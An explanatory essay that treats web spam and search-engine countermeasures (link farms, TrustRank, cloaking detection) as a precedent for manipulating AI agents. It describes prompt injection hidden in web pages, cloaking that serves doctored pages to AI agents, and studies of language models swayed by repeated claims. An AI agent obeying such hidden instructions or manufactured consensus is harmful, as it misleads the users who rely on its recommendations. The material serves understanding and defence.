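# Web spam and search-engine countermeasures as a precedent for manipulating AI agents

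## Web spam, and how an AI agent uses the same pages

Web spam is anything people do to make a search engine rank a page higher than its value to readers deserves. By 1996, site operators were loading their pages with hundreds of extraneous words so that search engines would list those pages among the legitimate results. Thirty years later, a company may instead publish a guide like Shopify's "10 best ecommerce platforms for small businesses", which ranks Shopify's own platform first. The guide's comparison table gives Shopify a user rating of 4.4, while Ecwid, which has the highest rating in the table at 4.7, is ranked seventh. L'ADN's *Les marques manipulent ChatGPT pour apparaître dans vos résultats* reports that The Atlantic found about sixty such rankings on Shopify's blog, always with Shopify on top, and describes them as a way to make ChatGPT recommend the company. Nothing in the guide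 itself confirms that purpose.

A person who landed on the stuffed page could tell at a glance that it was junk. The buyer's guide is harder to dismiss because it explains its method, lists prices and discusses the competition sensibly. An AI agent may also read the guide in the customer's place. An agent is a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to answer in ordinary language) that searches, reads pages and takes steps for a user, such as writing a report or choosing a product. The simplest kind is an AI assistant, a chat product such as ChatGPT that searches the web and returns one written answer with sources. Whether thirty years of work against pages like the stuffed one also helps against the guide depends on how search engines and agents each use what they find.

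### What counts as spam

*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) defines spamming as any deliberate human action meant to give a page "an unjustifiably favorable relevance or importance", given the page's true value. Relevance here means how well the words of a page match the words of a search. Importance means the page's general standing regardless of the search, which engines infer mostly from links. An engine combines the two into the score that orders its results.

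The taxonomy has two branches, boosting and hiding. Boosting raises a page's score for relevance or importance. Spammers can boost relevance by placing words in the body of a page, its title, its web address, the descriptive tags in its code or the clickable text of links that point to it. Repeating a few words raises the page's ranking for one search, while adding a whole dictionary makes it match thousands of rare ones. Some spammers insert their terms into copied news articles or combine sentences from several sources. They boost importance by collecting links, because ranking methods such as PageRank treat a link as a sign that a page matters.

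Hiding conceals the boosting from visitors and from the search company's reviewers, but does not itself raise a page's score. Spammers may make text the same colour as the background, redirect visitors instantly to another page, or use cloaking, which shows the search engine one version of a page and people another. They hide the boosting because a person who saw it would object.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina estimated that 10 to 15% of web content was spam, based on three manual counts from 2002 and 2003: 8.1% of 751 pages, 6.9% of 535 pages and 18% of 748 sites. The estimate is rough, partly because the count of sites drew equally from twenty bands of link importance, which gave heavily linked sites far more weight than they have on the web. They also conceded that the people counting may have judged spam by different standards.

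The line between spam and legitimate optimization has never been settled. Search engine optimization (SEO) means changing pages or links to rank higher in search results, by permitted or forbidden means. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina granted that some optimizers help authors write well-structured pages, but held that most engaged in spamming. Some optimizers counted a page as spam only if it ranked for searches unrelated to its topic, and they sold their other methods as "ethical". Under a stricter definition, any change made to a page solely because search engines exist was spam.

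Recipe blogs are an awkward middle case. According to a passage from The Atlantic quoted in beSpacific's *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized*, recipe writers came to believe that Google favoured longer, more distinctive articles, so they put rambling family memories above the ingredients. If the memories add nothing for the cook, they are spam by the 2005 definition, though few people would call them that. Google judges more by purpose than by value. Its link policy, for instance, forbids links that exist "primarily for the purpose of manipulating search rankings", but allows paid links that are labelled as sponsored in the code. Neither test settles whether Shopify's list is spam, because the list may well help a shopkeeper and the company had several reasons to publish it.

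The same argument now extends to generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing and placing content so that AI-generated answers cite it or recommend what it promotes. Some GEO is hard to fault. Deccan Herald's *Chatbot marketing* reports that in late 2024 Stacy Simpson, the marketing chief of the health-software firm Athenahealth, found that chatbots lacked information about some of her company's products and took details from websites that nobody had updated in years. Supplying current facts helps the reader as well as the firm. Caixin Global (2026) contrasts this benign form with what people in China call "poisoning", which means flooding the internet with false information to manufacture a consensus. Most of the trade, including the self-ranking lists, falls between the two. Google's definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its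 search results.

### From crawl to click, and from question to answer

A search engine and an agent process the same page in different steps. The table lists the steps in order and shows how a manipulator could exploit each one.

| Step | What a manipulator can influence | Does a person see the page? |
|---|---|---|
| **Search engine** | | |
| Crawl: software fetches pages by following links | How many pages exist, and which version the software receives | No |
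| Index: the engine stores words and links | Wording, titles, link text | No |
| Rank: the engine scores pages for a search | Relevance and importance | No |
| Show: the engine lists results | The title and the short extract | Only those few lines |
| Click: the user opens a result | The page as visitors see it | Yes |
| **AI agent** | | |
| Split: the model turns a question into searches | Nothing directly, but the searches are often predictable | No |
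| Retrieve: a search system selects pages | The same scores as in ordinary search | No |
| Read: the model takes in the text | Every claim, figure and superlative | Rarely |
| Combine: the model merges what it read | How many sources seem to agree | No |
| Answer or act: the model replies, or takes a step such as a purchase | The outcome, through the earlier steps | Only if the user opens a source |

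Boosting acts at the ranking step. A classic measure of relevance multiplies a word's share of the page by its rarity in the whole collection. In Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's example, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, a share of 0.2, and occurs in 4 of 40 documents, a rarity of 40/4 = 10. The page scores 0.2 × 10 = 2 for that word. A spammer has no real control over the rarity, but if "apple" made up 15 of the 30 words, the score would be 5. A higher score can bring a person to the page, but that person can still leave after seeing the text.

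An agent relies on much of this machinery for retrieval, the step that selects the pages a language model will read before it answers. According to Mint's *How businesses are manipulating ChatGPT results*, a Wall Street Journal column, OpenAI says that ChatGPT draws on its own search index, outside search technology such as Bing and licensed data, and court filings indicate that it also buys copies of Google's results. A Google spokesman told the same columnist that the AI features in Google's search rely on its core ranking systems. Spam that raises a page in conventional search rankings therefore also makes the page more likely to reach an agent, and a filter that removes it from those rankings protects both search users and agents. L'ADN instead describes bots gathering text to train the models. Training can also carry a company's claims into a model, but a model that retrieves pages can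 repeat something that appeared last week without being retrained.

An AI agent splits a question into searches before it retrieves any pages, but this is less of an obstacle to manipulators than it might seem. In *The Proof*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive describes asking ChatGPT for a firm good at integrating SEO with paid search advertising. ChatGPT searched for the top agencies in each field and merged the two lists. Seer complains that companies the writer had never heard of came out ahead. The agency was hardly a neutral observer, and it reports that a later version of ChatGPT searches differently. Still, the episode shows how an unusual question can be reduced to a few ordinary "best" and "top" searches, for which anyone can write a page in advance.

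An AI agent differs most from an older search engine in how it reads a page. Evan Bailyn, who runs the optimization firm First Page Sage, told the Mint columnist that his company plants what it calls a "brand authority statement" on at least ten websites, most of them belonging to other clients. For a maker of hot tubs, the statement might be "highest-rated for sciatica". A person would probably skip the boast, but Bailyn says that chatbots look for superlatives because they have to construct a narrative. He is selling the service, so his word is weak evidence of how well it works. L'ADN describes a related problem on the forum site Reddit, where bots take in spam that seems to answer a specific question, even if users recognize it as spam and vote it down.

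Ten blogs with the same phrase can then pass for ten opinions when the model combines its sources. How well this works depends on the subject. Nick Koudas, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the same columnist that a model is easier to sway where it has little prior knowledge. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports an experiment that is consistent with this. Researchers posted about a concept they had invented on sites that AI search tools cite, and four of the tools cited it within a week. The tools mostly did not pick up the researchers' other topics.

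However, an AI system can cite a page without recommending its publisher. Allsopp (2025), in *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, studied 26,283 source URLs for the marketing-software company Ahrefs and found that recently updated "best" lists were the most prominent type of page among ChatGPT's sources, including lists whose publishers ranked themselves first. The SEO commentator lilyraynyc, in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, checked 100 business searches on three dates between April and June 2026 and concluded that, for many sites, Google's AI answers had begun to cite the site's list but recommend the competitors on it. If she is right, the step in which an AI system combines sources into an answer can filter out self-promotion as well as mislead users.

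Few agents so far complete the last step of a purchase alone. aicentral's *The New Middlemen* reports that OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout, its feature for buying inside ChatGPT, in March 2026 after finding that users compared products there but rarely paid. They preferred to finish on the merchant's own site. So a person still looks at the shop, but not necessarily at the reviews and rankings that led the assistant to name it. A spammer who writes for agents has less reason to hide boosting from human visitors when there are few of them. According to figures from the internet company Cloudflare, cited by L'ADN, agents already account for 57.6% of web traffic and people for 42.4%.

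### Misleading content and prompt injection

A page can steer an agent in two ways. It can contain misleading content, which sways the agent by appearing to be evidence, or a prompt injection, which is text the agent wrongly obeys as an instruction.

The Apollo-9, a fitness wristband that did not exist, is a clear case of misleading content. On 15 March 2026 China Central Television broadcast a demonstration in which an industry insider promoted it. According to China Media Project (2026), he used Liqing, a program sold openly on a Chinese shopping site, to produce invented specifications and AI-written reviews from fictional consumers. Caixin Global puts the output at just over ten articles. The absurd specifications included "quantum-entanglement sensors" (The Star, *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers*, 2026). Within days two chatbots ranked the wristband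 among their top choices. The broadcast did not name the chatbots (TechRepublic, *China Probe*), so the result is hard for others to check.

Mediafax's *Cum încearcă firmele să influențeze răspunsurile ChatGPT și Gemini* describes an example of prompt injection in which web pages contain instructions, invisible to human visitors, for chatbots to treat certain sites as trustworthy or to recommend certain products. Virji (2026), in *The Grounding Wars Are Coming*, warns business buyers about the same practice. The commercial aim may be the same as the Apollo-9's, but the hidden text works as a command and offers no evidence.

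The difference matters for defence. A common safeguard for agents is a permission check, in which the user or developer fixes what the agent may do and software blocks everything else. An agent might be allowed to search the web and compare prices, but not to send email or spend more than a set sum. This can stop an injected command that calls for a forbidden action. It doesn't stop a command merely to praise a product, though a filter can at least look for text written as a command. A permission check would not block the Apollo-9 recommendation, because the user asked for a wristband and the agent did only what the user had authorized. It searched, read reviews and named one, but it relied on bad evidence. Catching the error would require checking whether the reviewers were real and recognizing that a dozen articles came from one source, which are problems that search engines and review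 sites have faced for decades.

### Timeline

- 1996: The Boston Herald prints the earliest known use of "spamdexing", another name for web spam.
- 1998: Page, Brin, Motwani and Winograd publish their report on PageRank.
- 2003: Google releases Florida, a ranking update that penalizes keyword stuffing.
- 2005: Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina publish their taxonomy.
- 2006: Google removes BMW's German site from its results for using doorway pages, which exist only to catch searches and pass visitors on.
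- 2011: Google launches Panda, a ranking update against low-quality sites.
- September 2025: Chatbot links send people to websites more than 230 million times in a month, by a Similarweb count that Mint reports.
- March 2026: China Central Television broadcasts the Apollo-9 demonstration.
- May 2026: Google states that its spam policies cover AI-generated answers in Search, as PPC Land (2026) records.
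- October 2026: Southern reports the experiment with the invented concept.

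## Link farms and link-based ranking

A page's author controls every word on it, so anyone who wanted a higher relevance score for "apple" could repeat the word. Links are harder to fake because the useful ones are on other people's pages. In *The PageRank Citation Ranking*, Page, Brin and colleagues (1998) used links to measure how much interest and attention a page attracts, and Google built its search engine around the method. Spammers responded by creating pages of their own to link to the pages they wanted to promote.

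### Links as votes

PageRank treats a link as a vote for the page it points to. Votes from important pages count for more, and a page that links to many others splits its vote equally among them. Page, Brin and colleagues compare the method to a person surfing the web at random. At each page, the surfer follows one of the links with probability c, called the damping factor and usually set to 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random page on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run.

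On a web of N pages, the score of a page is

(1 − c)/N + c × (the sum, over all pages that link to it, of each page's score divided by its number of links)

A page with a score of 10/N and five links passes 0.85 × (10/N)/5 = 1.7/N to each page it links to. Because every score depends on other scores, a computer starts with equal scores and repeats the calculation until the ranking of pages stops changing.

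Many pages contain the word "university" equally often, so a search engine cannot use word counts to tell a university's home page from a student's essay. Links distinguish them, because far more sites link to the home page. PageRank scores a page using links across the whole web, so a small local change barely affects the score. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) write in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* that people at first considered PageRank highly resilient to spam for this reason.

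### What a link farm earns

Spammers can exploit the first term of the formula. Every page receives (1 − c)/N from the random jump even if nobody links to it, including a page a spammer has just created. This is only 15% of an average page's score, but a spammer can easily create many pages. A link farm is a group of pages that exist to raise a target page's ranking by linking to it, which concentrates these small amounts on the target. Any system that gives each newcomer a little initial weight is open to the same attack from sybil identities, which are many accounts or sites that one party controls but that pass as independent.

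Suppose that a spammer owns a target page and k boosting pages. Each boosting page links only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. Pages outside the farm also link to the target and pass it a total score of λ, after damping. If the target's score is p, each boosting page receives an equal share of it on top of the random jump and scores

b = (1 − c)/N + cp/k

The target receives the outside score, its own share of the random jump and the damped score of every boosting page:

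p = λ + (1 − c)/N + ckb

Putting the first equation into the second gives p = λ + c²p + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N. Moving c²p to the left and dividing by 1 − c², which equals (1 − c)(1 + c), leaves

p = λ/(1 − c²) + (ck + 1)/((1 + c)N)

With c = 0.85, 1,000 boosting pages and no links from outside the farm, the target scores 851/1.85, or about 460, in units of 1/N. The average page scores 1/N on a web without dead ends, so the target scores about 460 times the average. If the target does not link back, the boosting pages have only their minimum score to pass on, and the target scores 0.15 × 851, or about 128 times the average. Linking back multiplies the target's score by 3.6 because 72% (0.85²) of the score that leaves the target returns to it two clicks later.

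Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, derive the same formula, except that their first term is cλ/(1 − c²) because they measure the outside score before damping. They also prove that, for a given set of pages and a fixed amount of outside score, the target's score is highest exactly when the boosting pages link only to the target, the target links only to boosting pages, and every outside link leads to the target. The target's score is the same whether it links back to all the boosting pages or to just one.

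A single link from outside the farm can add as much to the target's score as hundreds of boosting pages. If a page has 1,000 times the average score and ten links, one of which leads to the target, it passes on 0.85 × 100/N = 85/N. The farm's circular structure raises this to 306/N, which is what 667 extra boosting pages would add. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call such links "hijacked" and mention web directories and unmoderated bulletin boards as sources. A spammer can add boosting pages at will, but has little control over an outside page's score or how the page divides it.

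Spammers can also combine their farms. If two owners with 1,000 boosting pages each link their targets to each other and drop the links back to the boosting pages, both targets rise from 460 to 851 times the average score. They gain because less of the score stays on the boosting pages, where it does the owners no good. In larger alliances, however, some farms can lose. In an example by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, ten farms had between 1,000 and 10,000 boosting pages each. All ten gained when every target linked to every other, but when the targets linked in a ring, the largest farm ended up with less than it would have had alone, so its owner had reason to leave or to charge the others.

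Efficient alliances are harder for a search engine to detect because they can take so many forms. Four farms can connect their targets in 1,606 ways that all yield the highest possible total score. A filter can still catch careless farms, because software often builds them to a regular pattern. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina cite work by Fetterly and colleagues, who looked for unexpectedly large numbers of pages with exactly the same number of links and found that the vast majority of those pages were spam, though this test misses irregular farms. Another method looks for groups of pages that circulate score among themselves, but it also picks up bloggers who often link to each other.

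### TrustRank

Gyöngyi and colleagues started from good pages instead. Good pages seldom link to bad ones, because people who write useful pages have little reason to send readers to spam. If experts identify some good pages by hand, a computer can follow the links from them and treat the pages it reaches as probably good, with less confidence at each further link.

They illustrate the method, TrustRank, on a web of seven pages, four good and three bad. It works as follows:

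1. **Choose candidates.** Experts cannot inspect the whole web, so they should start with pages from which links lead to many others. TrustRank finds these by running PageRank with every link reversed. Pages 2, 4 and 5 come out on top, with scores of 0.13, 0.10 and 0.09.
2. **Judge them.** An expert inspects the three pages and finds that 2 and 4 are good and 5 is bad.
3. **Assign trust.** Pages 2 and 4 become the seeds and receive half of the trust each. The other pages start with none.
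4. **Propagate it.** In each round, every page divides 85% of its trust equally among the pages it links to, and the two seeds receive a fresh 15% between them. The calculation runs for twenty rounds.
5. **Rank.** The final scores determine the order.

The table gives the outcome, with ordinary PageRank on the same links for comparison.

| Page | Quality | Links to | PageRank | TrustRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
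| 1 | Good | 2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | Good | 3, 4 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 3 | Good | 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 4 | Good | 5 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 5 | Bad | 6, 7 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 6 | Bad | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 7 | Bad | None | 0.06 | 0.05 |

PageRank places bad page 5 above good page 4, and TrustRank reverses them. But TrustRank gives good page 1 a score of zero, because no other page links to it, and it places page 5 above good page 3. Page 5 ranks that high because of a single link from page 4, without which all three bad pages would score zero. The expert had marked page 5 as bad, but TrustRank only denies bad pages a starting share of trust and doesn't stop trust from reaching them later.

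For the full-scale test, Gyöngyi and colleagues took the complete index of the AltaVista search engine from August 2003 and grouped its several billion pages into 31,003,946 sites. Many of the top seed candidates were spammers' copies of the Open Directory, a volunteer-maintained list of websites, which ranked high because they linked to so many places. The researchers therefore kept only sites that appeared in a major web directory, which cut the first 25,000 candidates to about 7,900. They inspected the top 1,250 of these by hand and accepted 178 as seeds. Each seed site had an identifiable organization behind it, such as a university, government body or company, which made it less likely to turn into spam later.

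To test whether this worked, they sorted all the sites by PageRank and divided the list into twenty buckets, each with 5% of the total score. The top bucket contained 86 sites and the bottom one 5 million. They drew fifty sites from each bucket. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, including 135 spam sites. They then divided the TrustRank list into buckets with the same numbers of sites.

Under PageRank, spam made up almost 20% of the second bucket and 50% of the ninth and tenth. Under TrustRank, the top five buckets contained almost no spam. It was concentrated further down the list, making up 31% of the eleventh bucket, for example. Spam sites from PageRank's second bucket fell seven buckets on average under TrustRank, while good sites mostly kept their places.

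Each of these percentages is based on at most fifty sites, which Gyöngyi classified himself after learning to identify spam by watching a search company's experts. The difference at the top of the list is still large enough to take seriously. TrustRank was much less useful for obscure sites. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so it could not separate the good ones from the bad. If a search engine had kept only the top ten buckets, it would have lost 45% of the good sites in the sample, and 14% of what it kept would still have been spam.

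Links like the faulty one from page 4 to page 5 are common on the real web. Spammers post links on unmoderated message boards. They also set up what Gyöngyi and colleagues call a honey pot, a useful resource such as a copy of software documentation, which attracts honest links and contains hidden links to spam. TrustRank limits the harm by dividing a page's trust among its links, so a link from a page with hundreds of them transfers little. Site owners can also add the nofollow attribute to a link's code, which tells search engines not to count the link as an endorsement. But a farm can still gain significant trust if a trusted site links to it from a page with few other links.

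### Spam mass, private blog networks and Penguin

Search engines can use the same data to find spam directly. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a measure called spam mass, which estimates how much of a page's PageRank would disappear if the random jump led only to known good pages. If p is the ordinary score and p′ the score after this change, the relative spam mass is (p − p′)/p.

The farm with 1,000 boosting pages and no outside links has a spam mass of 1, because its whole score comes from random jumps to the spammer's own pages. If it gains the outside link worth 85/N, and that link's score derives entirely from good pages, the target scores 766/N, of which 306/N comes from good pages. Its spam mass drops to 0.60, or to 0.33 with three such links. A spammer can escape detection by acquiring more links from respectable sites, though that costs more than adding pages. In the AltaVista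 index, the method flagged 25,000 sites, and about 95% of them were targets of very large farms. Smaller or better-connected farms could remain below the threshold.

Private blog networks, which are link farms made to look like collections of unrelated blogs, take advantage of this gap. The operator typically buys expired domains that reputable sites still link to, fills them with articles and inserts links to clients. The old links bring trust into the network, which raises the clients' TrustRank and lowers their spam mass. The operator uses different designs and hosting companies to hide the common ownership. Search engines can still find such a network by other means. In March 2012, BuildMyRank, one of the larger services, told its customers that Google had removed most of its network from the index.

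Google turned to the sites that benefited from such links on 24 April 2012, when it launched Penguin, an update that lowered the rankings of sites Google believed were violating its quality guidelines. The announcement gave keyword stuffing and unusual linking patterns as examples of violations, the latter including links unrelated to the surrounding text. Google did not publish the signals it used, so outsiders cannot tell whether Penguin contained anything like TrustRank or spam mass.

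According to the announcement, Penguin affected about 3.1% of English searches enough that a regular user might notice. The figure was roughly 3% for German, Chinese and Arabic, and 5% for Polish, where spam was more common. These figures count searches whose results changed and don't measure how much link spam survived. Early versions demoted offending sites, which then could not recover until a later release. In September 2016 Google made Penguin part of its core ranking system and began to discount spam links instead of demoting the whole site. Under Penguin, a bought link that Google detects is now more likely to waste the buyer's money than to hurt their site's ranking.

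### Repeated claims as votes

AI agents seldom count links themselves, but link counts still affect which pages they see, because the search systems that supply those pages use links to rank them. The agent then has to weigh what the pages claim, and decide whether ten blogs that praise the same hot tub represent ten independent opinions or only one.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) starts from a statistical formula for a simple version of this problem. If the errors of k sources follow a bell curve, and the correlation between any two sources' errors is ρ, the sources are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten unrelated reviewers (ρ = 0) count as ten, ten reviewers who share half their errors (ρ = 0.5) count as 1.8, and ten copies of one press release (ρ = 1) count as one. By this measure, the dozen or so articles about the Apollo-9 wristband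 were worth little more than a single article, because they all came from one program. PageRank overcounts in a comparable way when it adds up a thousand votes from one owner's link farm.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. The models had to choose between pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or product. They generally trusted a government agency over a newspaper, and either of these over a private person or a social media account. This resembles a rough, built-in version of TrustRank's preference for sites with an identifiable authority.

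When Schuster and colleagues showed the social media table twice under the same account name, all 13 models came to prefer it to the government's table. The repetition shifted their preference by 30 percentage points on average, and two copies from different accounts shifted it by 34. But when the researchers showed the table once and named both accounts above it, the shift was just 6 points and the models still preferred the government's table. So the models responded much more to the repeated text than to the number of accounts behind it. Telling them that repetition should not influence their choice helped, but usually not enough. Giving one small model extra training and a prompt to consider credibility reduced the effect by up to 79%.

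Search engines can easily remove exact copies, so paraphrases are the more realistic threat. For *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions and web documents on both sides of each. Naphade then gave four models up to ten documents that contradicted their initial answer, using either distinct documents or rewordings of a single one. The rewordings changed more answers in every model. DeepSeek-R1-8B changed its answer in 76.5% of cases with rewordings and 67.6% with distinct documents. For a Gemini 2.5 model, the rates were 75.6% and 63.7%.

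Part of that difference may have arisen because the paraphrases were clearer or started from a better argument. A language model wrote them, while the distinct documents were paragraphs taken from the web, most of them weak as evidence. In the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents were more effective when there were only one or two, but paraphrases became more effective as the number of documents increased. When Naphade first showed the models one document from each side, they changed their answers less often. Llama then gave distinct documents more weight than paraphrases, though smaller models did not always do so. He suggests that retrieval systems should look for dissenting pages, which would make a manufactured consensus harder to sustain.

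Neither experiment closely resembles an ordinary shopping question. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), a paper on answering from retrieved documents (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), points out that one experiment tested only verbatim copies in a conflict between two claims, and the other used questions without a settled answer. The models are also well behind current ones, and the forced-choice test did not let them reason step by step.

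More recent work suggests that the effect varies by model. *GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) let agents explore a network of evidence in which several paths could lead back to the same source. The extra paths shifted some models' judgments more than others', but they led every agent without special training to spend more of its search on material it had already covered. Training the agents to avoid this reduced the repetition, but they also reached fewer distinct sources and became less accurate on scientific claims, so a crude penalty for repetition can apparently keep an agent from finding evidence it needs.

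Shao and colleagues measured that effect with current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In their test, two sources each issued three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt disclosed how strongly the reports from one source depended on each other, so the models' answers could be compared with an exact probability. Three agreeing reports from one source should have counted as three independent reports if their errors were independent, as 1.7 at a dependence of 0.3, as 1.3 at 0.6, and as one if they were pure copies.

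The researchers then told the models to count each source once, a common remedy for double counting. When errors were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their average squared error rose by 0.044. This is almost exactly the loss that the rule itself causes, so their answers had been close to perfect before. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also lost accuracy when errors were independent, but gained about as much when the reports were copies. Counting each source once therefore helps against a link farm, but reduces accuracy when three honest reviewers happen to write for the same magazine.

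The models in this test knew how the reports depended on each other. An agent that reads ten web pages usually doesn't, because the pages rarely disclose who paid for them or which text they copied. Work on link farms suggests some practical ways to detect such dependence. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe thousands of web addresses for camera cases that had different host names but led to the same machine. A search engine that checks for this can count the pages as one source before an agent reads them. Judging by the text alone, an agent could take them for the work of thousands of shops.

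## Pages written for the ranking system: keyword stuffing, cloaking and content farms

The camera-case addresses shared one machine, which a search engine could check. Spammers also control what each page contains and who sees it. They have filled pages with search terms, shown crawlers a different page from the one people see, and published thousands of articles on whatever people search for. Search engines needed a different kind of detector for each tactic.

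### Keyword stuffing

The relevance score in the "apple" example multiplies a word's share of the page by its rarity, so every repetition pays. Later formulas make each repetition worth less than the one before. In BM25, a widely used one, a page's score for a word is

rarity × f(k + 1)/(f + k(1 − b + bL))

where f is the number of times the word occurs, L is the page's length divided by the average length, and k and b are constants, often 1.2 and 0.75.

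A page of average length, 300 words, that contains "mortgage" six times has a BM25 score of 13.2/7.2 = 1.83, leaving out the word's rarity, which the page cannot change. If a spammer adds the word another 54 times, its share of the page rises from 2% to 17%. The simple measure rises more than eightfold, but the BM25 score rises only to 2.15, and repetition cannot take it past 2.2.

The formula discourages repeating a word but barely penalizes adding different ones. If the spammer adds 54 different words once each instead of repeating "mortgage", the score for "mortgage" drops only from 1.83 to 1.79, and the page also scores 0.93 times the word's rarity for each new word.

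Pages stuffed in this way are statistically unusual. In *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics*, Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2004) reasoned that machine-made pages would differ measurably from the rest of the web, and found that pages with extreme statistical values were very likely to be spam. They used two crawls, one of 150 million pages and one of 429 million, according to a blog post, *Using Statistics to Detect Search Engine Optimization Spam* (2011).

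*Content evaluation* (2006), a patent application by the same researchers, explains many of the measurements. One measurement divides the number of host names a page links to by the number of machines behind them. A page that seems to recommend fifty travel sites, all on one machine, has a ratio of 50. The researchers also measured how much the word count varies across a site's pages, because software that fills in a template produces pages of nearly equal length. These tests can wrongly flag legitimate sites, since an online community may also have thousands of host names at a single address.

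Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, used the words on pages to detect spam. They drew 17,168 English pages at random from 105 million that Microsoft's MSN Search had crawled in August 2004, and inspected each by hand. They judged 2,364 (13.8%) to be spam. The table shows some of the features they measured.

| Feature | Why spam differs | Finding |
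|---|---|---|
| Words in the title | Some engines give title words extra weight | Titles of 24 words or more were more likely spam than not, but only 1.2% of pages had one |
| Average word length | Joined words such as "freemp3" match searches typed without spaces | Half the pages averaging 8 letters were spam, and all those averaging 10 |
| Compression ratio | Repeated text shrinks more when software compresses it | 70% of pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less were spam |
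| Share of the 500 commonest words that appear | Some stuffed pages contain most of them | Spam rose sharply where 75% or more appeared |
| Likelihood of three-word sequences | Random words form sequences that nobody writes, and copied text repeats common ones | Spam was more frequent at both extremes |

Compression, the best single feature, caught only 27.9% of the spam, so the researchers trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests with thresholds learned from labelled pages. They then combined ten trees, each new one trained with more weight on the pages that earlier trees had misclassified. On pages left out of its training, this combined classifier caught 2,037 of the 2,364 spam pages (86.2%) and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 good ones.

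That is an error rate of 3.1%, compared with 13.8% for a filter that flags nothing. This is a good result, but applied to all the English pages in the crawl, the same false-positive rate would have flagged about 660,000 legitimate pages as spam. The test also used pages whose makers had not encountered this classifier, and a spammer who knew about the compression test could evade it by not repeating text.

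Experiments on AI search have since tested whether keyword stuffing also influences a language model once it reads the page.

### How cloaking works and how detectors find it

Stuffed pages put visitors off, so many spammers showed them only to crawlers. A site can do this because every request for a page carries information about the sender. The user-agent string names the software, and Google's crawler uses the name Googlebot. The IP address shows which network the request came from. The referrer, if the browser sends one, is the page where the visitor clicked the link, so a site can show a scam only to people who arrive from Google. Some sites also keep track of visitors and show each one the scam only once, so anyone who comes back to check won't see it.

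*Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues) examined ten cloaking services from the underground market and found lists of more than 50 million IP addresses linked to search engines and security companies.

Cloaking detectors download the same page under different identities and compare the copies. But honest pages also change from one visit to the next. Wu and Davison, in *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*, used a filter to pick out suspicious differences and a trained classifier to decide which pages were cloaking.

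Wang, Savage and Voelker (2011), in *Cloak and Dagger*, built a faster system, Dagger, to track cloaking over time. Dagger visited each search result as a user who had clicked on it, as Googlebot, and as a user who had arrived another way. It first discarded pages whose text was nearly the same for the user and the crawler, which removed almost 90% of them. Next it compared the user's version with the search result's snippet, which preserves some of what the real crawler had read. Finally it compared the HTML structure of the user's and crawler's versions, because a blog's text changes often but its layout rarely does. Of 317 flagged Google results checked by hand, 29 were harmless, although they did serve different content to crawlers.

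Dagger did not have Google's IP addresses, so a site that checked addresses could tell that its Googlebot was fake. Dagger could still detect the cloaking, because the site had to show its scam to people to earn money, and the harmless page it gave the fake crawler looked different from the scam. In a sample of 20,000 cloaked results, more than half checked for Google's addresses, and Dagger detected them all. However, the sample consisted of pages already known to be cloaking, so it provides little evidence about any that Dagger had missed.

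Between 1 March and 1 August 2011, the researchers crawled more than 47 million search results. For trending searches, cloaked pages peaked at 2.2% of the top 100 results on Google. They were far more common in searches for medicines, averaging 9.4% on Google, 7.7% on Yahoo and 4.0% on Bing. For "viagra 50mg canada", the share on Google was 61%. Spammers can spend months raising a page's ranking for a drug name, but trends pass too quickly for that.

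Search engines did respond to cloaking. Nearly 40% of the cloaked results for trending searches left Google's top 100 within a day, compared with 20% of results in general. But more than 80% of the pages were still cloaked a week later. Many belonged to hacked sites, whose owners had little chance of noticing because they saw the usual page when they typed in the address. Only someone who clicked on the search result saw the scam.

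### Pages that recognize AI agents

A site operator who wants to mislead an AI agent can serve it a doctored page while people see the ordinary one. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes an attack in which a site identifies AI agents and serves them a version that nobody else sees. The paper is mainly about prompt injection, but a site could deliver an inflated rating or an invented product test the same way. The paper shows what an attacker could do but doesn't measure how many sites do it.

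Some agents are easy to recognize. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) traced the collectors behind chatbots' answers by placing unique markers on websites and matching them to the visitors that picked them up. ChatGPT's collector identified itself as OAI-SearchBot, while other systems used generic names. Many chatbots seemed to take their material from search engines without visiting the sites. In that case, a site can get doctored text to the chatbot by cloaking against the search engine's crawler alone, as in 2011, and the search engine's checks for cloaking also protect the chatbot.

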